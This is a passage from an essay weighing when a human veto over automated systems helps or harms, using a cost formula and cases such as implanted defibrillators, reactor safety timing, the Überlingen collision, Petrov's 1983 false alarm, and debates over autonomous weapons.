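Defenders of human control can accept this evidence and reply that the problem is badly designed checks. If operators have too little time or no evidence of their own, designers should provide both, and there is some evidence that this works. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted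 serious errors in its advice on three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal showing how reliable its advice on each case was likely to be. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

Three other language models produced the ratings behind the traffic light, so a good part of the improvement came from machines checking a machine, with the physician deciding what to do when they disagreed. That may be an excellent arrangement, but it is quite different from relying on a person's own judgment to catch the machine's errors.

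Redesigning a check can also have side effects. Jabbour and colleagues hid the predictions that were likely to be wrong and told the clinicians that the model was leaving the decision to them. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated, as if they took a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and no hospital would have those in advance.

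Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person review all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across experiments and may have other causes. The Swedish screening programme does a version of this by assigning a second radiologist only to the scans where one is most likely to be useful.

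The reply rightly shows that a failed check doesn't prove checks are useless. But anyone who gives it must also show that the better check works, and a rule that merely requires a person to be present doesn't require that. Airports have a method that others could copy. Software inserts pictures of guns and knives into the X-ray images of real luggage, and managers record how many each screener notices. This gives them a measured value for c, and the regular appearance of fake weapons probably also helps keep the screeners alert. A hospital could likewise plant errors in its AI's readings, provided it removed them before they reached a patient. It would also have to count the correct readings that its radiologists overturned, or it would overstate the benefit of the check.

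## When a human veto is worth its delay

A needless shock from a defibrillator is painful, but failing to deliver a needed one can kill the patient. The algebra for reviewers gave these errors equal weight. A better test of whether a person should be able to stop a machine weights each kind of error by the harm it does.

Suppose a machine proposes an act and a person can block it. The test needs five quantities:

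- p is the chance that the proposed act is right.
- s is the share of wrong acts that the person stops (the earlier algebra called this c).
- d is the share of right acts lost because the person refuses them by mistake or answers too late.
- W is the harm of a wrong act.
- M is the harm of missing a right one.

Without a veto, the average harm per proposal is (1 − p) × W. With one, some wrong acts still get through and some right ones are lost, so the average harm is (1 − p) × (1 − s) × W + p × d × M. The veto helps when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

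(1 − p) × s × W > p × d × M

The left side is the harm the veto prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes.

"Veto" here covers both a person in the loop and a person on the loop. With a person in the loop, d is likely to be larger, because the system can't act until that person approves.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a similar test for whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Their test also includes how common real failures are, which strongly affects p. For example, if a detector catches every real attack but gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and real attacks come once a century, about 97% of its alarms will be false.

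The formula covers only acts the machine proposes, so it leaves out the value of an operator who notices an emergency the machine has missed. It uses an average for W, which undervalues a person who stops only the worst errors. It also compares a veto only with no veto, when changing the machine's settings might be better than either. And it counts only the person's effect on safety, so it can't settle who ought to authorise a killing.

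### The defibrillator

Take an implanted defibrillator that has to wait for someone's approval, with these illustrative values: p = 0.9, s = 0.9, d = 0.95, W = 1 and M = 1,000. For each shock the device proposes,

harm prevented = 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09

harm caused = 0.9 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 855

The value of 1,000 for M is a guess, but the veto would do more harm than good even if M were much lower. If missing a needed shock were no worse than giving a needless one, the veto would still cause 0.855 units of harm and prevent 0.09.

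d looks easier to dispute, since someone standing by might approve the shock quickly. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who collapsed with ventricular fibrillation in front of a witness. Each extra minute before the first shock was associated with a 6% lower chance of leaving hospital alive. These patients had no implanted defibrillators, and most got chest compressions while they waited, so the figure is only a rough guide. But if an approver always answered in exactly one minute, making d 0.06, the veto would still cause 54 units of harm for every 0.09 it prevented.

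Real devices are wrong somewhat more often than one time in ten. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* (Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,998 patients at a Copenhagen hospital. For every 100 patients followed for a year, 2.34 had a first correct shock and 0.49 had a first inappropriate one, so p was about 0.83 for first shocks. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* reports that 75 of 336 shocks in the OPTION trial were inappropriate, so p was about 0.78. The usual cause of an inappropriate shock is a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the heart's upper chambers. With p at 0.78, the veto would prevent 0.2 units of harm and cause 741.

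Inappropriate shocks are still a problem because they are painful and patients come to dread them, but doctors have reduced them by changing the devices' settings. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* gives an average rate of 6.4% a year across 16 trials published between 2002 and 2015, and 1.9% in a study that combined better detection software with better settings. (These are yearly rates, so they can't be used as 1 − p, which is a share of shocks.) *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* describes a rapid fall after doctors raised the heart rate that triggers a shock and made the device wait longer before acting. The devices did not become worse at treating dangerous rhythms.

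Newer defibrillator designs can bring back the problem of inappropriate shocks. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* found that 7.1% of patients had one in the first year with a device whose wire sits outside the heart and veins.

There is also a defibrillator with a veto button, which seems to work well. Some patients wear the device in a vest for a few months while doctors decide whether they need an implant. When the vest detects a dangerous rhythm, it vibrates, sounds an alarm and lights up. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* explains that a conscious patient can hold off the shock by pressing the button, and that the vest fires if the patient doesn't respond.

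*Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (Veltmann, Winter and colleagues, 2020) followed 781 people who wore the vest. It gave 13 appropriate shocks and two inappropriate ones. Patients pressed the button in 47 other episodes. In 23 of these, the rhythm came from the upper chambers, so a shock would have been inappropriate. If every press prevented a shock, patients stopped 23 of 25 inappropriate shocks, close to the 0.9 in the example.

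The other 24 presses held off shocks for sustained ventricular tachycardia, which is the kind of rhythm the vest is there to treat. Counted mechanically, patients blocked 24 of 37 correct shocks, a terrible value for d. Yet nobody in the study died of a heart rhythm while using the vest. Veltmann and colleagues infer that these patients' hearts were still pumping well enough, and that the rhythms ended by themselves within minutes. Anyone awake enough to press the button probably doesn't need the shock yet, and anyone who urgently needs it can't press. M is therefore small in exactly the cases where the veto operates. (A bystander who pressed the button for an unconscious patient would destroy this advantage.)

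### Reactors and fighter jets

Reactor designers also assume that people will be too slow. An unnecessary shutdown costs the owner some electricity sales, while a missed one can melt the fuel, so M is far larger than W. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, calls for safety systems to start automatically when a fault develops quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. No human action should be necessary for about half an hour.

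Operators may still act in that half hour, but the plant's safety case can't depend on it. ONR also wants operators to be able to start a safety system but not to cancel a correct automatic action. European regulators apply the same 30 minutes to reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for those elsewhere in the plant. It also requires designers to consider how an operator who misdiagnoses the fault could make things worse.

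In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut itself down within seconds of a fault, and emergency pumps started sending water to the core. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but misleading instrument readings made the operators think the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency flow, and about half the core melted.

ONR accepts that simpler facilities may justify a period shorter than half an hour, and it does not apply the half-hour rule to severe accidents, which go beyond what designers planned for. In those, people may have to improvise early because no automatic system covers the situation. ONR began consulting on a new edition of its general principles this year.

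In a fighter jet, the available time is only a second or two. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system acts without the pilot's input, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

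*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Ground collisions account for three-quarters of deaths in the F-16, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading it, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

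Its designers worried that pilots would switch it off if it interfered with their flying, so they made it wait until almost any alert pilot would already have pulled up. This keeps p high, because a pilot still diving at that point probably hasn't noticed the ground. In tests that ended in 2010, the system pulled up 1,670 times without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of thumb used for software testing, that supports a failure rate of no more than about one in 560, which is far higher than one in a billion but much better than relying on an unconscious pilot.

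### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a device called TCAS that warns pilots of possible collisions. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how long remains until they come closest. At high altitude, it gives a traffic warning 48 seconds before that point and an instruction to climb or descend 35 seconds before it, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. If both aircraft carry the device, the two units coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. The pilots should start the manoeuvre immediately, without asking air traffic control.

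On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 60 passengers and nine crew was on a crossing path with a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two pilots, both at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was handling the whole area alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart because of a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision alert and the main telephone line.

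| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic warning |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS gives the Tupolev "climb" and the Boeing "descend"; the Boeing's pilot starts down |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of either instruction, repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 19 | He tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is to their right, but it is coming from the left |
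| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent while he is busy with the late arrival |
| 8 | TCAS gives the Tupolev "increase climb" |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the device's instruction was to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

The German air accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) gives two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction instead of the one from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Both crews acted as their airlines had trained them. The Tupolev crew's manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool for avoiding a collision and TCAS an additional one, while the Boeing crew's manual put TCAS first.

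The formula treats each veto as a separate event, but here the danger came from combining two decisions. The planes collided because the Boeing's pilots followed their device while the Tupolev's pilots followed a person. If both crews had obeyed their devices, one plane would have climbed and the other descended. If both had ignored them, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended, and they might have missed each other.

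A similar conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 with more than 400 people aboard to descend. Its crew obeyed him despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft was following its own TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747.

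CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the European text, now requires pilots to follow their collision-avoidance device immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception is when obeying would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into a hillside. This leaves the pilot with a narrow veto and the controller with none. Once a pilot reports following the device, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

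Pilots don't always comply with TCAS instructions. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) examined 1,373 of them in European radar data covering nine million flight hours. Among instructions lasting at least eight seconds, crews had followed 38% correctly by the eight-second mark and were moving in the opposite direction in 34%. Among those lasting at least 12 seconds, crews had followed 55% correctly by the 12-second mark.

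The danger is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Two-thirds of the instructions were to level off, which TCAS often tells crews to do when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards heights that are safely apart. The study couldn't establish whether poor compliance made flying less safe, and its authors were reworking the analysis after comments. But the study shows that giving a machine's instruction legal priority doesn't ensure that people follow it. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre correctly.

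### Petrov's false alarm

For nuclear weapons the formula gives the opposite answer. Suppose a warning system produces 0.5 false alarms a year and 0.01 real ones, so that an attack comes once a century. If officers stop 90% of the mistaken launches but also lose half of the justified responses, then s = 0.9 and d = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative too. In a year,

harm prevented = 0.5 × 0.9 × W = 0.45 W

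harm caused = 0.01 × 0.5 × M = 0.005 M

The veto helps unless a missed response is more than 90 times as bad as a mistaken launch, and it is hard to believe that the difference is that large. A mistaken launch could start a nuclear war that would otherwise not have happened, and the other side would probably fire back. A missed response comes after the enemy has already attacked, and retaliating would not save the cities that the incoming missiles were about to hit.

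Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. An alarm sounded, and the screen displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile. The system rated the warning as highly reliable and soon reported four more launches. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

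Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, since that would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate in full. He knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it, and the ground radars showed nothing. He had no proof, and later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was false were about even. Investigators concluded the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missiles.

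Petrov had what people need to catch a machine's error: evidence the satellites didn't supply, knowledge of how the system worked, and the authority to call the warning false. He had only minutes, but the question was simple enough to answer in that time.

One success is weak evidence that s is as high as 0.9. Petrov was an engineer by training, and he later suggested that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, might have passed the alarm on as an attack. The country's leaders would still have had to decide how to respond. Other false alarms also ended safely. In November 1979 a training program made American screens show a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false missile counts. Officers checked with the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack. But this record is biased towards success, because a failed check that started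 a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

The best argument against the veto is that it could weaken deterrence and make a real attack more likely. An enemy may be more tempted to attack if it thinks a surprise attack could kill the president or leave too little time to respond. In 2019 two American nuclear strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles were leaving so little time to respond that the United States should consider an automated system that could order retaliation.

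If an attack, a mistaken launch and a missed response each count as one unit of harm, the veto prevents 0.445 units a year under the illustrative numbers. Each extra attack it invited would add 1.5 units, one for the attack and 0.5 for the chance of missing the response. The veto would therefore have to invite about 0.3 extra attacks a year to cancel its benefit, which is 30 times the rate assumed at the start. Missile submarines make such a large increase unlikely, because they can survive a surprise attack and retaliate days later on a human order.

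### Promises about nuclear launch

Governments have mostly accepted that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." about using them, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the US defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

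These promises are weaker than they sound. The Lima statement expressed a position the two leaders shared, but gave neither country a way to check on the other, and Biden left office two months later. The American statute states a policy but sets no penalties or technical requirements. Congress can repeal it, and a president can replace the 2022 policy without Congress's approval. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, joined none of these statements.

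They also protect different parts of the process. Petrov worked on the warning side, where software might now combine satellite and radar data into a single assessment. A government could automate his job and still keep the promise made in Lima, because a president would decide whether to launch. But the president would see a conclusion that nobody had questioned. The 2022 American policy covers this better because it includes actions that inform the decision, though it doesn't specify how much independent evidence the people in the loop must have.

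### Do higher stakes call for a human?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that last-minute human intervention is least reliable where people most want to rely on it. When the stakes are low, people can usually see an error and reverse it. In combat they have little time and poor information, and what they do is often irreversible. Santoro therefore thinks that many people are wrong in important respects when they believe human approval matters more as more lives are at risk.

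Good evidence supports his description of crises. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data under stress, and ONR would not count on a reactor operator to diagnose a fault within half an hour, the time a missile takes to fly between continents. In the formula, a crisis lowers s and raises d.

But even a poor veto can be worth having when nearly all alarms are false and waiting does little harm. Suppose the officers in the nuclear example panicked and stopped only 10% of mistaken launches. The veto would still help unless a missed response was more than ten times as bad as a mistaken launch.

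High stakes alone are no reason to add a human, because multiplying both W and M by a million doesn't change whether the inequality holds. High stakes are a reason when they raise the harm of acting wrongly much more than the harm of waiting, and people who want a human involved whenever stakes are high are probably imagining cases like that. In a cardiac arrest, the patient's life is at stake, but the harm comes from waiting.

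Santoro gives the example of soldiers who have a report linking a threat to a white van when one drives into view. It may carry explosives or a family. Santoro disputes the claim that only someone on the spot can interpret the context, such as how the van is moving. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect a stressed soldier to do better. He thinks commanders should set the balance between missed threats and dead civilians in advance, as a matter of policy.

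He is right about the policy. A soldier with seconds to decide shouldn't also have to work out how many civilian deaths are acceptable. His argument about new situations is weaker. Engineers could have programmed the Soviet system to distrust an attack by only five missiles, but they hadn't, and Petrov was able to think of it that night. A person also doesn't need to judge an unfamiliar situation better than the model does. It may be enough to recognise that it is unfamiliar and hold off, if holding off is fairly safe. It may not be safe if the van is approaching soldiers at a checkpoint.

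Santoro wants to keep human operators but have them watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing individual targets. Petrov did something similar when he doubted the satellites, but the approach works only if operators have evidence from outside the system, as he did.

The answer can also change from day to day for the same machine. For a Patriot battery, p is high during a mass missile attack, when people it protects could die because it waited for approval. Over Iraq in 2003, p was much lower, so a second look was worth far more. A commander can consider this when choosing the battery's mode, usually with more time to think than the crew will have when an alarm sounds.

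## Where the analogy with autonomous weapons holds and where it fails

Waiting for a person's approval can cost lives on a battlefield as well as in a hospital. Likenesses of this kind lead some people to think that one rule should cover weapons and civilian machines alike, but the comparison can support two opposite rules. One argument starts with the weapons:

1. No machine may kill people unless a person checks the act.
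2. Ventilators and driverless cars are like autonomous weapons in every respect that matters.
3. So no machine may run a ventilator or a car unless a person checks what it does.

The other starts with machines that people already accept:

1. Machines may run ventilators and cars with no person checking each act.
2. Autonomous weapons are like ventilators and driverless cars in every respect that matters.
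3. So machines may fire weapons with no person checking each act.

An argument from banning weapons that kill without a human check to banning driverless taxis assumes that the same rule should cover both. So does an argument from allowing the taxis to allowing the weapons. Someone who accepts this assumption has to give up either the taxis or the ban on the weapons, while someone who rejects it can keep both but has to explain how the two cases differ.

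Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the ethics of AI at Stanford University, compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars. He points out that many AI researchers want self-driving cars on the road quickly because people make poor split-second decisions, and asks how many soldiers might die waiting for someone to approve an act that a computer could start instantly. He concludes that we are morally obliged to use an AI weapon that can do a dangerous job in a human's place. But he bases this on a principle from the philosopher B. J. Strawser, that leaders must protect their soldiers as far as they can without making it harder for them to act justly. Critics of autonomous weapons think the weapons do make it harder to act justly, so the principle does little to settle the disagreement.

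Emilia Javorsky, a physician who campaigns against autonomous weapons, also thinks that one principle covers both medicine and weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she notes that the American Medical Association wants AI to support doctors' judgment, not replace it, and she finds it absurd that other people are discussing weapons that kill without any human judgment. She wants to ban only the weapons, but her principle, that algorithms should not decide who lives and who dies, could easily apply to a defibrillator that detects no dangerous rhythm and gives no shock. Writing for the same institute, Taylor Jones (2021) asks more narrowly in *Why support a ban on Autonomous weapons?* that humans keep control over "the decision to take a life". That wording excludes the defibrillator, but perhaps not a car that swerves into one person to spare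 five.

The fullest defence of the shared premise is Dombrovszki's *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), which argues that almost every objection to the weapons also applies to driverless cars, and that people should therefore welcome both or reject both.

### What the machines have in common

Dombrovszki is right about many of the similarities between self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Both can kill by mistake, both can be hacked, and both may use learned models whose output even the programmers can't predict. He doubts that recognising a soldier in uniform is any harder than driving in city traffic, with its unwritten rules, roadworks and police officers waving cars through. Both are also attractive partly because they can react quickly, whether to a child running into the road or a missile approaching a ship.

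Bored supervisors are also a problem in both cases. *When human beings are like drunk robots* (Sparrow and Howard, 2017) argues that an ordinary driver who has stopped watching a car that is 99.9% reliable needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to understand what is happening. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers about 27 metres in two seconds and 400 metres in 30. A car could track the driver's gaze and require attention, but then there would be little point in owning it. Sparrow and Howard don't expect remote operators to do better, since someone outside the car knows even less about the situation. They conclude that the safest driverless car is one that needs no supervision.

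Some engineers suggested that an autonomous weapon should call a human operator whenever it faced an ethically difficult choice. Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, answered that recognising a difficult choice takes as much ethical judgment as resolving one, so a machine that can't be trusted to resolve it can't be trusted to know when to call either. That goes a little too far, because engineers could make the weapon call whenever it detects an unarmed person, which requires no ethical insight. But the call would take time, and the enemy might jam the radio.

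These similarities are good reasons to demand evidence that both kinds of machine are reliable, and not to count on a bored supervisor for either. They don't establish the shared premise, which also requires that the machines have no important differences.

### Five mixed cases

A taxi and an attack drone differ in so many ways that comparing them doesn't show which differences matter. It is more useful to look at machines that combine features of both:

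- The Phalanx, the ship's close-in gun, firing at incoming missiles.
- The same gun facing an aircraft with a crew. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* lists high-speed aircraft among the threats that the gun can engage automatically.
- Software that decides which patients get scarce ventilators. During the covid pandemic, several American states had plans for ranking patients by how badly their organs were failing. The software would apply such a ranking with nobody reviewing the result.
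- A driverless car that endangers a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk.
- A police robot that decides for itself when to shoot. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot, but officers steered the robot and set off the bomb.

| | Gun and missiles | Gun and crewed aircraft | Ventilator software | Car and pedestrian | Police robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use force on people to achieve its aim? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
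| Does anyone try to deceive it? | Yes | Yes | Occasionally | Occasionally | Yes |
| Do the people at risk consent or benefit? | The crew benefits | The pilot does neither | Most people benefit from the rule | No consent, some benefit | The suspect does neither |
| Can it safely do nothing? | No | Sometimes | No | Usually | Usually |
| Does it need a legal judgment at the moment it acts? | Rarely | Often | Not if the hospital sets the rules beforehand | Rarely | Yes |
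| Can a few people use it to kill many? | No | No | No | Only by hijacking a fleet | Yes, with enough robots |

These differences matter here only if they give a reason to want a person to check the act. Some may make an act worse whether a person or a machine does it, which is not an objection to letting a machine do it.

### Killing as a way to succeed

A perfect driverless car would hardly ever kill anyone, while a perfect attack drone would kill the soldiers its commander sent it to kill. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser, who object to autonomous weapons, rely partly on this difference. Dombrovszki reports their argument that companies build driverless cars for peaceful purposes and that the cars will rarely make lethal decisions, whereas the weapons will make them all the time.

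His reply to the point about frequency is that combatants are legitimate targets, so the comparison should count only non-combatants killed by accident. He thinks the gap is slight on that count. But this reply assumes that there is nothing wrong with a machine killing a legitimate target, which the three philosophers dispute.

His answer about purpose is better. He argues that in a just war, these weapons are meant to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner with fewer losses. Quillette's *In defence of combat robots* (2018) similarly argues that democratic armed forces exist for defence and security, which they can also achieve by deterring, capturing or wounding an enemy. That is true of the war's purpose, but the weapon still serves that purpose by using force on people, whereas a taxi company gains nothing when its car hits somebody.

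The ship's gun shows that the difference doesn't depend on whether a machine is a weapon. When the gun works perfectly against a missile, nobody dies, as when the taxi works perfectly. Against a crewed aircraft, the same gun with the same software may kill the pilot when it succeeds. Even then, the gun uses force on people to achieve its purpose, which isn't strictly to kill them. The Navy would be satisfied if the pilot ejected, and the laws of war forbid shooting at a pilot parachuting from a stricken aircraft. Likewise, the police robot would have done its job if the suspect surrendered.

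Software that allocates ventilators is harder to classify. Even if it works perfectly, some patients will go without a ventilator and die. But the hospital doesn't use those deaths to save the others. If a patient recovered without a ventilator, the hospital would be glad and its plan would work just as well. A driverless car may also have to choose between victims. Lawfare discusses whether a car in an unavoidable crash should minimise deaths even if that means sacrificing its passengers. Here too, the engineers would be glad if nobody died.

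When deaths are only failures or unwanted side effects, a lower death toll is most of the case for letting the machine act. A lower toll is a smaller part of the case for a machine that uses force on people, because a low error rate concerns only those it kills by mistake. Somebody also has to justify the deaths it causes when it works as intended. The objections from judgment and dignity depend on whether this requires a person to judge each death, and the fact that a weapon is meant to use force on people doesn't settle that.

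### Deception and doing nothing

An enemy wants the weapon to fail. In a 2014 article for the journal Ethik und Militär, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch noted that the US Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys and false signals among the possible causes of failure. Dombrovszki admits that camouflage and mimicry are normal in war, but he thinks they don't affect the most important distinction, between combatants and civilians, because everyone has an interest in keeping it clear. That is doubtful, since the guerrillas he mentions, who fight without uniforms, gain a good deal when the enemy takes them for civilians.

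Civilian machines also face some deception. A doctor who wants a ventilator for a patient might exaggerate the patient's chances. Sparrow and Howard expect drivers to cut in front of driverless cars once they learn that the cars always give way. But those drivers are exploiting the car's caution, so the car usually brakes.

The risk of deception doesn't by itself justify a human check. An enemy may send decoys along with its missiles, but a ship's gun that shoots at a decoy mostly wastes ammunition. The more serious error is to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy and kill its crew, as Patriot batteries did in Iraq in 2003. A human check is most useful where the wrong act would be grave and the person has evidence that the enemy can't easily fake.

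It also matters whether the machine can safely do nothing. A car can usually stop, and an attack drone can usually hold its fire, which is at least as safe for the people below as a stopped car is for pedestrians. The ship's gun can't safely wait when a missile is seconds away. By the veto formula, waiting does little harm for most attack drones but is disastrous for the gun. Kaplan's soldiers who die waiting for approval are in the ship's position, so his argument is strong for a weapon that defends people under fire but much weaker for one that searches for targets.

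A police robot can often wait when an officer might have to shoot in self-defence, because it has no life to protect. According to Sparrow, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, a leading advocate of autonomous weapons, argues that engineers can design robots to accept more risk so that they can be surer of their targets. Unless the suspect is threatening someone else, the robot can hold its fire while a person decides whether to shoot.

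Software that allocates ventilators has no safe state. If the staff do nothing, the ventilator sits unused or stays with the first patient to get it, and leaving it there is also a way of choosing who dies. But the staff usually have at least a few minutes, so a doctor could review the software's choice without the delay doing much harm. The lack of a safe state rules out human review only when there is also very little time to decide.

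### Consent and benefit

Consent only partly distinguishes civilian machines from autonomous weapons. A patient agrees to have a defibrillator and a passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian hasn't agreed to the risk from the taxi, just as an enemy soldier hasn't agreed to be a weapon's target.

Sparrow and Howard argue that people may have a right to risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to impose risks on others without their consent. That is a reason to prefer whichever driver is less dangerous to pedestrians, which may be the computer. Lack of consent therefore isn't an objection to machines in particular.

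Some defenders of military drones also appeal to consent. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. Sparrow extends the argument to autonomous weapons and replies that such consent is in many ways coerced. Civilians caught up in a war may have done nothing to cause it, and the attacker lets them choose only between two threats.

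The same could be said of the pedestrian, since nobody offers her a street without cars. But she probably also travels by car or bus, and she can vote for the politicians who regulate traffic. The civilian in a war zone usually gets nothing from the foreign army and has no say in what it does. Benefit and political voice seem to explain the different reactions better than consent does.

A weapon's target doesn't benefit from it, which is a reason to ask whether the attack is justified. But this doesn't show whether a human should fire, because an enemy pilot benefits no more from a human gunner than from an automatic gun. Who benefits doesn't settle whether a human should allocate ventilators either. Before they know whether they will need a ventilator, most people have a reason to support a rule that saves as many patients as possible. People with long-term illnesses may have less reason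 to, because a score that favours likely survivors could count against them from the start. Their objection would be equally strong whether software or a committee of doctors applied the score.

### Judgments of law

The laws of war protect soldiers as well as civilians. An attack on enemy combatants can be illegitimate because it would kill too many civilians or use needless force, or because the combatants have surrendered or can no longer fight. Sparrow gives examples that would be hard to judge from sensor data. An unconscious soldier may look just like one lying in ambush. A warship whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat may have the same radar profile as one that is ready to fire.

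Proportionality, the rule against causing too much civilian harm for the military gain, is even harder. The attacker has to consider how much the attack would achieve, whether other means would work, and what would happen if the attack were delayed. According to Ethik und Militär, the US Air Force has called this "an inherently subjective determination". Dombrovszki calls it a computational task and expects machines to do it better than people. A computer may well be better at estimating how many civilians are in a building, but someone still has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, because that number can't be computed.

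In 2016, Sparrow found it hard to imagine how any computer could make such judgments without human-level general intelligence, and he regarded machine perception as one of engineering's hard problems. AI has improved greatly since then, so his doubt that a machine could tell a rifle from a folded umbrella is out of date as a general claim. Proportionality is still hard to test, though. Testers can check whether a self-driving car stopped at a red light, but reasonable people disagree about many cases of proportionality, so there is no agreed set of right answers for measuring a machine's error rate.

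Driving takes some legal judgment, and Dombrovszki asks whether a driverless car could decide when to exceed the speed limit by 10%. But a car can keep to the limit if it can't determine whether speeding is justified, and traffic law doesn't require drivers to judge how many deaths would be acceptable for the sake of arriving on time.

In some settings, people can make most of the legal judgment in advance instead of judging each attack afresh. Sparrow accepts that there are few civilians in anti-submarine warfare or air-to-air combat, and that a commander might confine a weapon to an area where destroying any military object would be justified. He thinks autonomous weapons might distinguish military from civilian targets there better than people do, though recognising a crew that had surrendered would still be difficult.

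Firing the Phalanx gun at missiles takes almost no legal judgment, because destroying a missile rarely harms anyone. Firing at an aircraft takes more, because it could be an airliner, like the one the crew of the Vincennes shot down by mistake, or a fighter too badly damaged to be a threat. Newer versions of the Phalanx can also fire at helicopters, small aircraft and boats, and the Navy has described this role as one with a person in the loop. That seems sensible, because these targets are slower than missiles and more likely to be carrying people who mean no harm.

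Allocating ventilators takes judgment too, for example about whether a patient's age or disability may count. A hospital can settle this in advance and in public, which is probably better than leaving it to an exhausted doctor at the bedside. Software could then apply the rule. Police can't decide in advance to the same degree when a robot may kill. United Nations principles allow police to kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life, which depends on what the suspect is doing at that moment. The need for legal judgment is therefore a good reason for a human check on the robot and on the gun facing a crewed aircraft, but a poor one for the gun facing a missile.

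### How many people a few can kill

Javorsky's main reason for campaigning does not apply to ventilators. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she says she most fears weapons that can pick out groups of people on a large scale, perhaps by their faces or where they live. Such weapons could be as small and cheap as smartphones, and because they need no rare materials, criminals and terrorists could get them too. They would also carry out orders that loyal soldiers might refuse. Ethik und Militär makes the same point about abusive leaders, who would no longer have to fear resistance from their own forces.

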